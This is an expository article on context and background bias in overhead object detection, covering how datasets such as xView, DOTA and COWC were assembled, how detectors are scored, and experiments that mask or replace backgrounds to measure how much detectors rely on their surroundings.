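# Context and Background Bias in Overhead Object Detection Datasets such as xView and DOTA

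## How overhead detectors work and how context can mislead them

Overhead object detection means automatically finding aircraft, ships, cars, buildings and other objects in overhead imagery, which is taken from satellites, aircraft or drones. People use it for disaster relief, city planning and military intelligence. A detector is a model, now nearly always a neural network, that draws a box around each object in an image and labels it with a class. Researchers train and compare detectors on public image datasets in which people have already drawn the boxes. Two of the best known are DOTA and xView, a satellite dataset that Lam, Kuzma and colleagues presented in 2018.

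Context is everything in an overhead image other than the object's own pixels. It can provide a good deal of evidence about the object, because aircraft mostly stand on aprons and ships mostly lie in water. Three claims about context are easy to confuse but need separate support: that it carries information, that a given detector depends on it, and that this dependence makes the detector fail in new places. A detector can make little use of informative context, and one that relies on context can do so for years without harm if the places where it is used stay the same.

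### From a satellite image to a list of boxes

A detector takes in a grid of pixels, usually with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The ground sample distance (GSD) is the width on the ground that one pixel covers. At xView's GSD of 0.3 m, an object 3 m long is 10 pixels long, which is about as small as the dataset's objects get. The detector outputs a list in which each entry gives the corners of a box, a class name and a confidence between 0 and 1. The user picks a confidence threshold and discards the boxes that fall below it.

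The network processes an image through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour a few pixels wide, and later layers combine those responses over wider areas. The values used to predict a box for a ten-pixel car therefore usually summarise ground well beyond the car. During training, a program compares the network's boxes with those drawn by people and adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the error. Ordinary box labels don't mark which pixels belong to the object, so the network can learn to rely on the tarmac around a car if that reduces the error.

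Satellite images are far too big to go through a detector in one piece. An xView image covers a square kilometre and measures about 3,000 pixels on each side, so shrinking it to 300 pixels would turn a ten-pixel car into a single pixel. *Tackling the Background Bias in Sparse Object Detection via Cropped Windows* (2021) describes this mismatch between the size of the images and the size of a detector's input, and recommends training on cropped pieces of the full-resolution image. In its title, "background bias" means the excess of empty ground over objects, which is a different problem from reliance on surroundings. Cropped pieces used for training or testing are called chips. Lam and colleagues cut xView into 300-pixel chips without overlap and trimmed any box that crossed an edge. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite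 Imagery*, used 512-pixel chips that overlap by a fifth, so an object cut off at the edge of one chip is more likely to appear whole in the next.

Chip size also limits how much context a detector can use. At 0.3 m per pixel, a 300-pixel chip covers 90 m of ground and a 512-pixel chip about 154 m. The smaller chip may include an airliner and some concrete but not the runway or the terminal.

### How a detector earns its score

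To count as correct, a predicted box must have the right class and overlap a human-drawn box well enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a car's true box is 10 × 10 pixels, and the predicted box is the same size but 4 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 60 pixels and together cover 140, so the IoU is 0.43, and the car counts as missed under the common cut-off of 0.5. The same 4-pixel error on a building 100 pixels square gives an IoU of 0.92.

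Average precision (AP) then summarizes a detector's performance on one class. Suppose the test chips hold four aircraft and the detector returns five boxes. Sorted from most to least confident, they are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, which at the three right boxes is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The detector never finds the fourth aircraft, which contributes zero. AP is the average over the four real aircraft, (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69, though benchmarks calculate it in slightly different ways. The mean over classes is mAP, so if the same detector has an AP of 0.41 on ships, its mAP over the two classes is 0.55. Some papers report these scores from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100.

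Scores from different papers are often not comparable. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, use AP at an IoU of 0.5, which they call the widely adopted measure for aerial images. Al-Emadi and colleagues average AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. This is a much harsher test for small objects, because a box that is off by only a pixel or two can fail the stricter thresholds.

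### Three kinds of context

Some context lies inside the bounding box. Ford, Hutchison and colleagues (2023) point out in *Impact of Label Types on Training SWIN Models with Overhead Imagery* that xView's boxes run parallel to the edges of the image and most objects do not, so the boxes include ground along with the object. This is a particular problem for ships. A ship 100 m long and 20 m wide, treated as a rectangle and lying at 45 degrees, needs an upright box about 85 m on each side and fills only 28 per cent of it. The rest of the box is water or quay, which is also labelled "ship".

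Context also includes the surroundings outside the box, such as the apron, the road or a row of other parked aircraft. *Context-Aware Aerial Object Detection* (2024) gives a reason why these should be more regular in overhead images than in ordinary photographs. Seen from above, objects share one plane, hide little of each other and show little perspective distortion, so the relations between an object and its neighbours stay stable from image to image.

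The last kind is regional imaging style, which affects the whole image. It consists of the colour, light, season, land cover, building style and image processing typical of one area's imagery. Style can differ between regions even when the satellite is the same. *Training Domain-invariant Object Detector Faster with Feature Replay and Slow Learner* (2021) cites earlier work in which a model did worse on another region's images from the same satellite because the colours had changed. Style can also correlate with the labels. For example, if most of a dataset's harbours are on one hazy coast, haze will predict ships in that dataset. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a study of general-purpose image models, lists colour distribution among the features that earlier researchers found to correlate with particular classes.

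The effect of style is hard to interpret because low sun or a different colour correction alters the object's own pixels along with the rest of the image. A detector that does badly under a new style may have relied on the old background, or it may simply not recognise a car in the new light. The effect of scene type is just as hard to interpret. Panev and colleagues used an image generator to produce 5,453 artificial aerial scenes with varied settings, seasons and weather, and ran already trained vehicle detectors on them. The detectors repeatedly did poorly on urban and industrial scenes, even though the researchers report that sunny urban scenes are over-represented in the second version of DOTA. A familiar setting evidently does not guarantee a good score. City streets may be hard for detectors anyway, and each newly generated street also contains new vehicles.

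### Context as prior odds

Using context often helps detection. *Learning Spatial Context* (Heitz and Koller, 2008) improved the detection of cars in satellite images by having the model consider the regions around each candidate. *Dual Local-Global Contextual Pathways for Recognition in Aerial Imagery* (Marcu and Leordeanu, 2016) gives the example of a plain square, which is probably a building if it is in a residential area but probably not if it is in the middle of a road or a lake.

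Bayes' rule, in its odds form, makes the reasoning exact:

odds of an aircraft = (likelihood ratio from the object's look) × (prior odds from the place)

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier these pixels would be if the object were an aircraft than if it were something else. The prior odds are the odds of an aircraft at such a place before anyone looks at the object. To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. (The formula assumes that aircraft, and the things people mistake for them, look much the same wherever they stand.)

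The numbers in this example are invented. A smudge looks fairly like an aircraft, with a likelihood ratio of 20. On an airfield apron, where one candidate in five is an aircraft, the prior odds are 1:4, so the odds become 20 × 1/4 = 5, a probability of 0.83. For the same smudge on a road, the detector has learned prior odds of 1:1000, because aircraft almost never stood on roads in the training images. The odds become 20 × 1/1000 = 0.02, a probability of about 0.02, and the detector reports nothing at any ordinary threshold. That is sound in peacetime, when nearly all such smudges on roads are trucks or shadows. But if an air force has dispersed its aircraft to stretches of road and the true prior odds there are now 1:10, the correct odds are 20 × 1/10 = 2, a probability of 0.67, while the detector still outputs 0.02.

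So the road was good evidence one month and a shortcut the next, although the detector had not changed. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. On the emptied airfield, the detector makes the opposite error. If the true odds on the apron have fallen to 1:50, the correct probability for a smudge there is 0.29, but the detector still gives 0.83. An analyst who knew the new odds could correct for them only if the network kept its evidence from the place separate from its evidence from the object, and an ordinary detector combines the two into one confidence score.

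An object's location matters more when its pixels give weaker evidence of what it is. The table repeats the calculation for blurred, moderately clear and sharp views of the same aircraft, again with invented ratios.

| Place and prior odds | Blurred (ratio 2) | Middling (ratio 20) | Sharp (ratio 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apron, 1:4 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.998 |
| Road, learned odds 1:1000 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
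| Road, true odds 1:10 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.995 |

When the view is sharp, a detector reports the aircraft on the road even if its prior odds are badly outdated, but when the view is blurred, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the answer is little more than the prior. Overhead images are closer to the blurred case. A car ten pixels long covers at most a hundred or so pixels, and Marcu and Leordeanu expect context to matter most when resolution or light is poor, or when trees and taller buildings are in the way. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026), which tests detectors that take their class names as text, reports that scores decline on xView, where objects are often under 20 pixels. Size may not be the whole cause, since xView also differs from the other datasets in its classes and crowding. In a review of research on human vision, Oliva and Torralba argue that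 context should also help more when an object is strongly linked to a place. For example, a fire hydrant is always on the pavement, while a plate may be on a table or a shelf.

Most networks learn their priors implicitly, but Marcu and Leordeanu built one in explicitly. Their local network outlined buildings from a patch 64 pixels wide, while an area network used the surrounding 256 pixels only to classify the place as residential or not. The system set its threshold for buildings according to that classification. On images of European towns, the F-measure, which combines precision with the share of real building pixels found, rose from 59.8 to 60.6 per cent. The average gain was small, and the researchers had stopped training the networks early, but they report that the filter removed false buildings that the local network had detected in heavily textured ground.

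### Retraining without context, and removing it afterwards

None of this shows how much a given detector relies on context. *Noise or Signal* (2020), a study of everyday photographs, reports as separate findings that backgrounds can predict the class and that they influence a model's decisions. Two kinds of experiment are relevant here, and they address different questions.

One way to study the role of context is to blank out the objects' surroundings in every training image, train a new model, and test it on images blanked the same way. A high score means that the object's pixels are enough to learn the task. Another way is to keep a trained model's weights fixed and change the context in its input images. This measures context reliance, which is the change in a trained detector's output when only the context changes.

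Training a classifier without the background can give a very different result from removing the background after training. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested classifiers, which name the vehicle in an image chip but draw no box around it. The chips came from MSTAR, a set of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of ten military vehicles. SAR forms images from radar echoes, and they look unlike photographs. A network trained on full chips reached 99.1 per cent accuracy, and networks trained and tested on only a square around the vehicle still reached 98.5 per cent. Shaya also cites an experiment by Belloni and colleagues, who removed the background from the input of an already trained MSTAR classifier and saw its accuracy fall from 98 per cent to 33. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but both results can hold, since a classifier trained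 with the background can come to depend on it even when the vehicle alone is enough to learn from.

A network can also train on the background alone. Shaya blanked the middle of each MSTAR chip, leaving a frame 16 pixels wide, and a retrained network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. This shows that the background carries information, but not that the network given the full chip was using it. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) had earlier run a similar comparison, testing both people and machines on appearance alone, context alone, and both together, at low and high resolution.

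When backgrounds are removed only after a model is trained, the objects sit on a black field unlike anything in the training set, so some of the drop in score may come from the unfamiliar images rather than the lost context. Ford and colleagues found the reverse effect in classifiers trained on DOTA objects with every background pixel set to zero. These classifiers scored 88.8 per cent on chips with the background removed but 81.2 per cent on ordinary chips, even though they had never had backgrounds to rely on. Models trained with backgrounds scored 88.2 per cent on ordinary chips.

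Replacing the background behind an object with a different real one avoids the black field, though the joins may still show. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) did this with everyday photographs. Across five trained detectors, the number of missed objects rose by between 90 and 227 per cent. These increases are relative to each detector's original number of misses, which may have been small. The detector with the largest increase still kept 89 per cent of its AP, averaged over the range of backgrounds, so a study that reports only AP can overlook much of the effect.

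### Measuring the loss in a new place

Whether reliance on context causes failures elsewhere is a further question, and it needs test images from elsewhere. In-domain images come from the same source or region as the training images, out-of-domain images from a different one. Such tests usually take the detector as it is. Domain adaptation, by contrast, adjusts a trained model to a new kind of imagery, usually with unlabelled images from it. The common yardstick is the performance drop, the share of in-domain mAP lost out of domain:

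performance drop = 100 × (in-domain − out-of-domain) / in-domain

In one of their tests, Al-Emadi and colleagues report an mAP of 7.8 in-domain and 4.0 out-of-domain for the detector TOOD, and 11.0 and 5.6 for DINO. Both detectors' scores fell by 49 per cent, but DINO was still clearly the better detector in the new location.

A drop in performance does not by itself show what caused it. Shaya's second dataset, ATRNet-STAR, has 40 types of civilian vehicle, and its official scene-change test uses two plain scenes for training and three cluttered ones for testing. With full chips, accuracy fell from 96.8 per cent in the training scenes to 22.8 per cent in the new ones. With only a square around the vehicle, it fell from 94.7 to 30.8 per cent. The background outside the square therefore raised accuracy by about 2 points in the training scenes but lowered it by 8 in the new ones, which is direct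 evidence of a harmful shortcut. But the formula, applied to accuracy, gives a drop of 76 per cent with the full background and 67 per cent with most of it removed, so most of the failure has another source or comes from the strip of ground left inside the square.

The size of a drop also depends on the in-domain score. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for models under changed conditions, calls the measurement "a crucial but subtle question", because researchers often cannot build the in-domain comparison they want. Shaya's 96.8 per cent comes from held-out chips from the training scenes, and Shaya warns that chips of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates. If near-duplicates ended up in both the training and held-out sets, the in-domain score is too high and the drop is overstated.

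## How xView and DOTA were assembled, and what the first xView results showed

Near-duplicates are a risk in xView and DOTA, as in Shaya's radar chips. Both teams collected images around chosen sites, then split them between training and testing by image rather than by site. Their choice of sites also largely determined which objects appeared against which backgrounds.

### From a list of places to a million boxes

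Lam and colleagues, who included staff of two US defence bodies, began xView by drawing up a long list of object categories, which they cut to 60 classes. Most belong to one of seven parent classes, such as truck, maritime vessel or fixed-wing aircraft, but a few, such as helipad and storage tank, have no parent.

The xView team then used open databases to get the coordinates of mines, ports, airfields and other locations where the classes occur. They checked that satellite imagery covered each point and searched the imagery by eye for objects of the wanted class. If they found any, they drew a polygon around the area. Next they picked an image strip (the long band of ground that a satellite records in one pass) and laid a grid of 1 km squares over it. Every square that touched the polygon became an xView image. All the imagery came from WorldView-3 satellites.

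Labellers drew the boxes one square at a time. Each labeller handled one general category and marked every object in it that was at least about a fifth visible. If a labeller could tell that an object was a truck but not which kind, they gave it the parent class. To check the work, experts also labelled six squares from each batch. A batch passed if at least 75 per cent of the labellers' boxes matched the experts' and the labellers had found at least 95 per cent of the experts' objects. An accepted batch could therefore contain a fair number of boxes the experts would not have drawn. The finished dataset has about 1 million boxes over 1,400 km² of ground.

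### Where object and place become linked

xView's aircraft come largely from airfields because the team chose coordinates at airfields to find them. An aircraft on a road is included only if it lies in a square that the team chose for another reason.

Searching for images by eye makes the link between objects and their backgrounds stronger in the dataset than in the world, because it removes places where the object is missing. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 60 of 100 airfields have aircraft in view when the satellite passes. The team keeps those 60 and drops the other 40, so all the airfields collected for their aircraft contain some, compared with 60 per cent of real airfields. The grid adds some empty ground because it takes whole squares around the edges of each polygon, but the procedure still tends to leave out airfields with no aircraft, like the emptied one in the earlier example.

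Squares cut from the same strip share their light, season and processing, so the choice of strip links objects to an imaging style. This should matter little for a class with thousands of examples from many sites. Rare classes are more vulnerable. Lam and colleagues guaranteed only five examples of each class in each of xView's three splits, and the examples of a class that rare may come from only a few ports or mines.

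Some classes are places, such as construction sites, vehicle lots and shipping container lots. The parked vehicles and tarmac in a vehicle lot are part of the labelled object, but the same tarmac is context for each car on it.

Lam and colleagues aimed for an even spread of images over scene types, drew on several continents, and chose some image strips to include snow, cloud or temporary construction sites. These steps should weaken the link between a class and the look of one region. They do much less to weaken the link between a class and its usual kind of place, because an airfield has aprons with aircraft on them whether it is in snow or in a desert.

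### Neighbouring squares on both sides of the split

The public release of xView divides its objects among a training set (59.2 per cent), a validation set (20.8 per cent) and a test set (20.0 per cent). Published counts of its images differ. *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2021) gives 1,413, while *COFGA* (Dahan, Diskin and colleagues, 2021) gives 1,127. The difference is about a fifth of the larger count, which is close to the test set's share of the objects, so the smaller count probably leaves out the test set, whose labels xView's makers withheld to score a competition.

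Lam and colleagues assigned whole images to the splits. They say this made it hard to distribute the classes evenly, because the images are large and objects of one class cluster together. It also means that a single site can end up in both the training and test sets. An airport with a 3 km runway, for example, covers at least three images. If one is used for training and its neighbour for testing, the test image shows the same concrete in the same sunlight, and perhaps the other half of a row of aircraft.

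If each square had a 0.6 probability of going to training, independently of its neighbours, a test square from a four-square site would have a probability of 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94, of sharing its site with at least one training square. This is a rough estimate, because the team also had to place five examples of every class in each split.

Lam and colleagues do not measure how much the shared sites raise the scores. A direct test would train two detectors on equal numbers of squares, with squares from the test sites in only one of the training sets, and compare their scores on the same test images. Splitting xView by climate also keeps most neighbouring squares from being divided between training and test sets, but it changes the landscape as well, so it cannot isolate the effect of shared sites. An ordinary xView score is best taken as a score on partly familiar sites. That familiarity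 may inflate any performance drop calculated from the score, as near-duplicates may in Shaya's test.

### DOTA's sources and its missing locations

DOTA also began with coordinates. Ding and colleagues describe collecting them for airports, harbours and other areas of interest around the world, then fetching images of those places. They took pieces of Google Earth imagery, 800 to 4,000 pixels wide, that contained the objects they wanted, and kept images from other sources at full size.

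In DOTA 2.0, 10,186 of the 11,268 images come from Google Earth, 516 from the Chinese satellites Gaofen-2 and Jilin-1, and 566 from aircraft flown over Rotterdam by the firm CycloMedia. The ground sample distance (GSD) is 0.81 m for Gaofen-2, 0.72 m for Jilin-1 and 0.1 m for the Rotterdam images. For the Google Earth images it ranges from 0.1 to 4.5 m, so a car 4.5 m long may be 45 pixels long in one image and a single pixel in another. The GSD is known for only 30 per cent of the images.

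This mixture creates a link between image style and objects that doesn't reflect how objects are distributed in the world. The Gaofen and Jilin images are grey, while those from Google Earth are mostly in colour. Ding and colleagues report that labelled objects cover 3.7 per cent of the area in the Google Earth images but 0.3 per cent in the Gaofen and Jilin images, because the team had picked the Google Earth pieces for their contents. In version 1.5 the figures were 6.6 and 0.3 per cent. A detector trained on DOTA could therefore learn to predict fewer objects in any grey image, though the area figures alone can't show whether detectors do so.

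The released DOTA data do not give the images' locations. For the first version, described in *DOTA* (2019), Xia, Bai and colleagues recorded each image's exact coordinates and capture time to avoid duplicates. Ding and colleagues explain that version 2.0 omits locations because the task is to recognise objects from visual cues, and they consider an image's position insignificant for that task. Position matters for studying context, however, because without it outside researchers cannot easily hold out a region for testing or check whether a test image borders a training image. The Rotterdam images are an exception, but they cover only one city.

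Xia and colleagues randomly assigned half the images in the first version of DOTA to training, a sixth to validation and a third to testing, so that the training and test images would have similar distributions. This is reasonable for comparing detectors, but it makes the test a poor measure of performance in unfamiliar places.

Several of DOTA's classes, including harbour, bridge and roundabout, are fixed parts of a place as well as objects. Xia and colleagues hesitated over such categories because they often have no clear edge. They kept harbour because its border is fairly easy to define and their images had many harbours, and they thought its context might help detection. Version 2.0 added airports and helipads. These labels complicate experiments that remove the background. The quay beside a ship is context for the ship and also part of a harbour, so blanking everything around the ship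 deletes another labelled object.

### What changed between DOTA's versions

Version 1.5 uses the same images as version 1.0 but adds labels for objects less than 10 pixels across, along with a new class, container crane. Version 2.0 adds many large images with few objects in them. Ding and colleagues put four fifths of its objects in the test sets to discourage overfitting. They trained the same ten detectors on all three versions. The table gives scores out of 100 for the best detector, a Faster R-CNN with an added module (RoI Transformer) for objects at an angle.

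| Version | Images | Classes | Objects | mAP | Plane AP | Small-vehicle AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2018) | 2,806 | 15 | 188,282 | 73.8 | 88.3 | 77.5 |
| 1.5 (2019) | 2,806 | 16 | 402,089 | 65.0 | 71.9 | 52.1 |
| 2.0 (2021) | 11,268 | 18 | 1,793,658 | 52.8 | 71.8 | 42.1 |

The score fell from version 1.0 to 1.5 even though the images, and so the backgrounds, stayed the same. Part of the fall comes from the new class, on which the detector's AP was only 10, but the mean over the 15 shared classes also fell, from 73.8 to 68.7. Small vehicles lost 25 points and planes lost 16, while tennis courts, which are large and gained few new labels, lost almost nothing. This suggests that labeling more tiny objects in the same images can lower a class's score substantially, so background may not explain a low score.

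### The 2018 xView baseline

Lam and colleagues did offer such an explanation for their first xView results. They used SSD, the Single Shot MultiBox Detector, a 2016 network that predicts all its boxes in one pass and uses several of its layers to detect objects of different sizes. They trained it on three sets of chips. The first had only 300-pixel chips, the second had chips of 300, 400 and 500 pixels, and the third had the same mixed chips plus copies that were shifted, rotated, blurred or given added noise. They tested every version on 300-pixel chips. The scores run from 0 to 1.

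| Training chips | mAP | Passenger/cargo plane | Small car | Pickup truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pixels | 0.146 | 0.651 | 0.361 | 0.001 |
| 300, 400 and 500 pixels | 0.259 | 0.669 | 0.408 | 0.008 |
| Mixed sizes with altered copies | 0.155 | 0.610 | 0.365 | 0.000 |

These numbers are now of historical interest. The team stopped all training after seven days on four graphics processors, when the detectors trained on mixed chips were still improving, so the low score with altered copies doesn't show that such copies do harm. The team also made a new split of the data for these runs, with 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing, but does not say whether it split whole images or the chips cut from them. If it split the chips, parts of the same car park could have ended up in both the training and test sets.

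Lam and colleagues observed that the best-detected classes tended to be large and to have uniform backgrounds. They wrote that most planes stand on runways, which vary only slightly in appearance from image to image. Small cars are the second most common class in xView, but the detectors performed worse on them than on rarer classes that were larger and, in the researchers' words, "more contextually easy".

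### Size, chips and setting

This reading is plausible, but the baseline results cannot establish it. Lam and colleagues illustrate the uniform backgrounds with sample pictures of planes from four locations. They did not measure how much the background varies within each class, so that variation cannot be compared with the AP scores.

Size alone could produce a similar ranking. At 0.3 m per pixel, a 40 m airliner is about 133 pixels long and a 4.5 m car is 15, so the same small error in a box reduces overlap far more for the car. Xia and colleagues found a similar order among DOTA's classes. Their best detector on upright boxes had an AP of 80.3 for planes and 53.7 for small vehicles. They attributed the poor results on vehicles and ships to small size and crowding, and did not mention context. The same detector scored only 41.9 on helicopters, although many of them also stand on aprons.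 DOTA 1.0 has 822 helicopters and 14,085 planes, so the number of training examples may matter as much as the setting.

In xView, pickup trucks and small cars are similar in size and share the same roads and car parks, yet AP was 0.36 to 0.41 for small cars and below 0.01 for pickups. Neither background nor size can account for much of that difference. Pickups are far rarer, though the dataset has over a thousand of them, and they are easy to mistake for cars from above. When a detector labels a pickup "small car", it misses the pickup and may also add a false positive to the small-car results. Buildings also fit the researchers' reading poorly, because they were among the five best classes in all three runs even though their surroundings range from dense cities to open country. They are also the most numerous class.

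Construction sites show how the effect of chip size is hard to separate from other factors. They are xView's largest class by average area, at over 373,000 pixels, equal to a square about 610 pixels on a side. A 300-pixel chip covers 90,000 pixels, less than a quarter of such a site. Trimming therefore splits one site into several boxes, some of which may fill a whole chip and leave no surroundings to show where the site ends. The detector trained on 300-pixel chips had an AP of 0.017 on the class, and training on chips of mixed sizes raised this to 0.171. Lam and colleagues suggest that the small chips had cropped the sites too drastically.

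That may well be right, but larger training chips showed more of each site as well as more of its surroundings, and mixing the sizes also gave the detector more chips to learn from. The test chips were 300 pixels wide in both cases, so the improved detector had no additional context to use. Detection of buses and tractors also improved considerably, and they cover less than 500 pixels each, so a chip edge would seldom cut through one. Those gains could come from extra training data or a wider range of scales rather than from context.

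Even if uniform backgrounds were shown to help detection, there would be two possible explanations. The detector may have learned to expect planes on runways, which would be context reliance. Or plain concrete may contain little that resembles a plane, so the plane stands out and there are few false alarms. In the second case, the detector would probably also find a plane on an empty stretch of motorway, while a detector that relied on the runway might miss it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to change the background behind the same object, which the 2018 team did not attempt.

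### Scores in 2025 and 2026

xView remains difficult. Hurt, Bajkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained eleven detectors on both datasets, using 512-pixel chips that overlapped by 15 per cent. The best by AP at an IoU of 0.5 was CO-DETR, a large transformer model from 2023, with 19.7 out of 100 on xView and 67.3 on DOTA. Averaged over the stricter thresholds as well, its scores were 9.4 and 38.6. SSD, retrained under the same conditions, reached 9.7 and 45.4 at an IoU of 0.5.

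CO-DETR doubled SSD's xView score on the same test, but its 19.7 is still below the 25.9 that Lam and colleagues reported for SSD in 2018. The two studies used different splits and chips, and perhaps different rules for matching boxes, so the lower score does not mean that detectors have got worse.

Scores on DOTA depend heavily on the version. In *RiO-DETR*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report 81.8 on version 1.0, from the official test server, for a detector that draws angled boxes. Their smallest model, with 4 million parameters, reaches 78.4, which suggests that model size no longer matters much on this version. On version 1.5, *Explore Intrinsic Geometry for Query-based Tiny and Oriented Object Detector* (2026) reports 68.9 for its own method, about 4 points above the best of Ding and colleagues' 2021 baselines, but AP on container cranes was still only 23.2. Hurt and colleagues do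 not name their version, but their 280,196 objects are exactly those in the training and validation sets of version 1.5. They also used upright boxes, so their 67.3 is not comparable with the 81.8 for version 1.0.

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) uses a looser test on xView. It merges the relevant classes into aircraft, vehicles and maritime vessels, and accepts any predicted box with an IoU above 0.1. Under this test, the detector RTMDet has an accuracy of 86 per cent on aircraft, 77 on vehicles and 78 on vessels, and most of its errors are missed objects. These percentages cannot be compared directly with mAP, but they suggest that much of xView's difficulty lies in drawing tight boxes and telling similar classes apart. Aircraft still score highest, but only 9 points above vehicles, as one would expect if box precision and similar classes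 had caused a good part of the gap between planes and cars in 2018.

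## Hiding the surroundings of cars in aerial photographs

Two years before xView appeared, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested how much a car's surroundings help a network recognize it. They hid part of the surroundings, trained a network on what remained, and measured how much accuracy it lost. *A Large Contextual Dataset for Classification, Detection and Counting of Cars* (Mundhenk, Konjevod and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment and their dataset, Cars Overhead with Context (COWC). They expected context to help, since an object in a pond is probably not a car and one on a road between two cars probably is. Context helped only a little, and this experiment is the main evidence that it can matter little in overhead images.

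### Cars and things that look like cars

COWC consists of aerial photographs of six places: Toronto, Selwyn in New Zealand, Potsdam and Vaihingen in Germany, and Columbus and Utah in the United States. The images are all resampled to 15 cm per pixel, at which cars measure 24 to 48 pixels. Labellers put a dot on the centre of each of 32,716 cars, counting vans and pickups as cars but leaving out large trucks. They also searched every image for things that looked even slightly like cars and marked 58,247 of them as negatives, including boats, trailers, bushes and air-conditioning units.

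The lookalikes make the cars harder to recognise, and the team included context to compensate. But many lookalikes come from the same streets and yards as the cars, so context helps less in telling them apart than it would if the negatives were random pieces of ground. A trailer on a drive has nearly the same surroundings as the car beside it, though an air-conditioning unit on a roof does not.

For the classification task, the team cut patches 256 pixels (38 m) wide around the cars and negatives and added copies rotated in 15-degree steps. This gave 308,988 training patches and 79,447 test patches. A patch counted as a car only if its central 48 pixels contained one. Many negative patches therefore had cars outside that central area, so a network could not score well just by recognising a car park.

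To separate training from testing, the team divided the images into squares 1,024 pixels (154 m) wide and used every fourth square for testing. No patch spans both training and test squares, but a large car park can, so the test partly covers places that also appear in the training images, as in xView.

### Widening the view

In the masking experiment, Mundhenk and colleagues hid all of each patch except a central square, which started at 32 pixels wide and grew in steps of 32. For each size, they retrained GoogLeNet, an image classifier already trained on everyday photographs. Accuracy rose with every step until the square was 192 pixels wide, about 29 m, and then fell slightly. They suggest that a wider view adds irrelevant detail, or misleading hints from objects too far from the car.

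They plot the accuracies as a curve and conclude that context is usually "not all that important". They estimate that it might help only in the 1 or 2 per cent of cases where something hides much of the car or visibility is poor. Even some of that gain may not come from context, because the smallest window covers 4.8 m, which is shorter than the longest cars, so the first enlargement also revealed more of the car.

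A gain of 1 or 2 points is still large compared with the remaining errors. With 192 pixels visible, the team's best classifier, ResCeption, classified 99.14 per cent of test patches correctly. If context contributed 1 to 2 points, the error rate without it would have been between 1.9 and 2.9 per cent instead of 0.9, so context prevented roughly half to two thirds of the errors. In a search of a whole city, where a detector has to reject a vast number of places, that could mean many fewer false alarms for an analyst. The choice of network mattered about as much, since the older AlexNet scored 97.62 per cent with the same view.

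The surroundings can also be informative even when they add little accuracy, because they may repeat what the car's own pixels already show. In one of Shaya's radar tests, with 40 vehicle types and the same scenes in training and testing, accuracy was 87.3 per cent with only the vehicle visible and 90.8 per cent with the full chip. The background added only 3.5 points, yet a network trained on the background alone reached 63.3 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent by chance. *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (2020) reports a similar pattern in everyday photographs, where classifiers trained on context alone scored well but adding context to the object did not improve recognition overall. Mundhenk and colleagues did not hide the car and keep its surroundings, so their experiment measures only what context adds to a car already in view.

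### Training without Utah

The team also trained ResCeption on the other five places and tested it on Utah, where it classified 98.89 per cent of patches correctly. The 99.14 per cent score comes from a network trained and tested on all six places, so both the training and test images differ. A clean comparison would need that network's score on the Utah patches alone. Still, with 98.89 per cent correct, neither Utah's imaging style nor its streets can have misled the network much.

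This was a mild test of a new region. All six places are in wealthy countries with paved roads and similar cars, the images all have the same GSD, and Columbus is another American city. The network also only had to decide whether there was a car, whereas the radar networks that failed in Shaya's new scenes had to tell 40 types of vehicle apart.

### From centred patches to whole scenes

Detection is harder than classifying a patch centred on a candidate, because the network must search the whole image. Mundhenk and colleagues also tested detection, by sliding ResCeption in 8-pixel steps across ten scenes from parts of Utah far from the training patches. The scenes, each 307 m wide, included a water park and mountain forest, which the training patches lacked. The system found 250 of the 260 cars, with 20 false alarms. The scoring was lenient, because a car counted as found if at least half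 of it lay inside a fixed 48-pixel box.

Zuckerman, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous x, y Pixel Estimation and Feature Extraction for Multiple Small Objects*, built a COWC detector with a much narrower view. Their network, ALIEN, takes in an area 80 pixels (12 m) wide and detects cars in the middle 32 pixels. It found 95 per cent of the cars in COWC's held-out scenes, with 6 per cent false alarms. A detector can therefore do well on these images with only a few metres of the surroundings visible around each car.

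Zuckerman and colleagues report that training on chips somewhat wider than the 32-pixel cell improved performance significantly. They think the border helps the network identify cars that lie only partly inside the cell. If so, much of the benefit may come from seeing the rest of the car. They give no scores for other widths, so their results don't show whether a 29 m view would have helped further.

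### Networks that have learned to expect a background

Mundhenk and colleagues retrained the network for each window size, so their experiment shows that a car's pixels alone are nearly enough to learn the task. It doesn't show that a network trained with 29 m of ground ignores that ground. On the MSTAR radar chips, tests of what a network can learn without the background gave very different results from tests of whether a trained network uses it.

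The COWC team reports that its car-counting network counted cars even on lawns, but adds that the network might be biased against a car in water or on a rooftop. To find out, the team would have had to test a trained network on images of cars in such places.

Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later did this with seals in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*. They used a detector trained on 1,897 drone images from Glacier Bay in Alaska, without retraining it. They cut the seals out of 44 test images and pasted the seals from each image onto 15 artificial backgrounds, including cities, deserts and offices. Detection failed in only 42 of the 660 composites, or 6.4 per cent.

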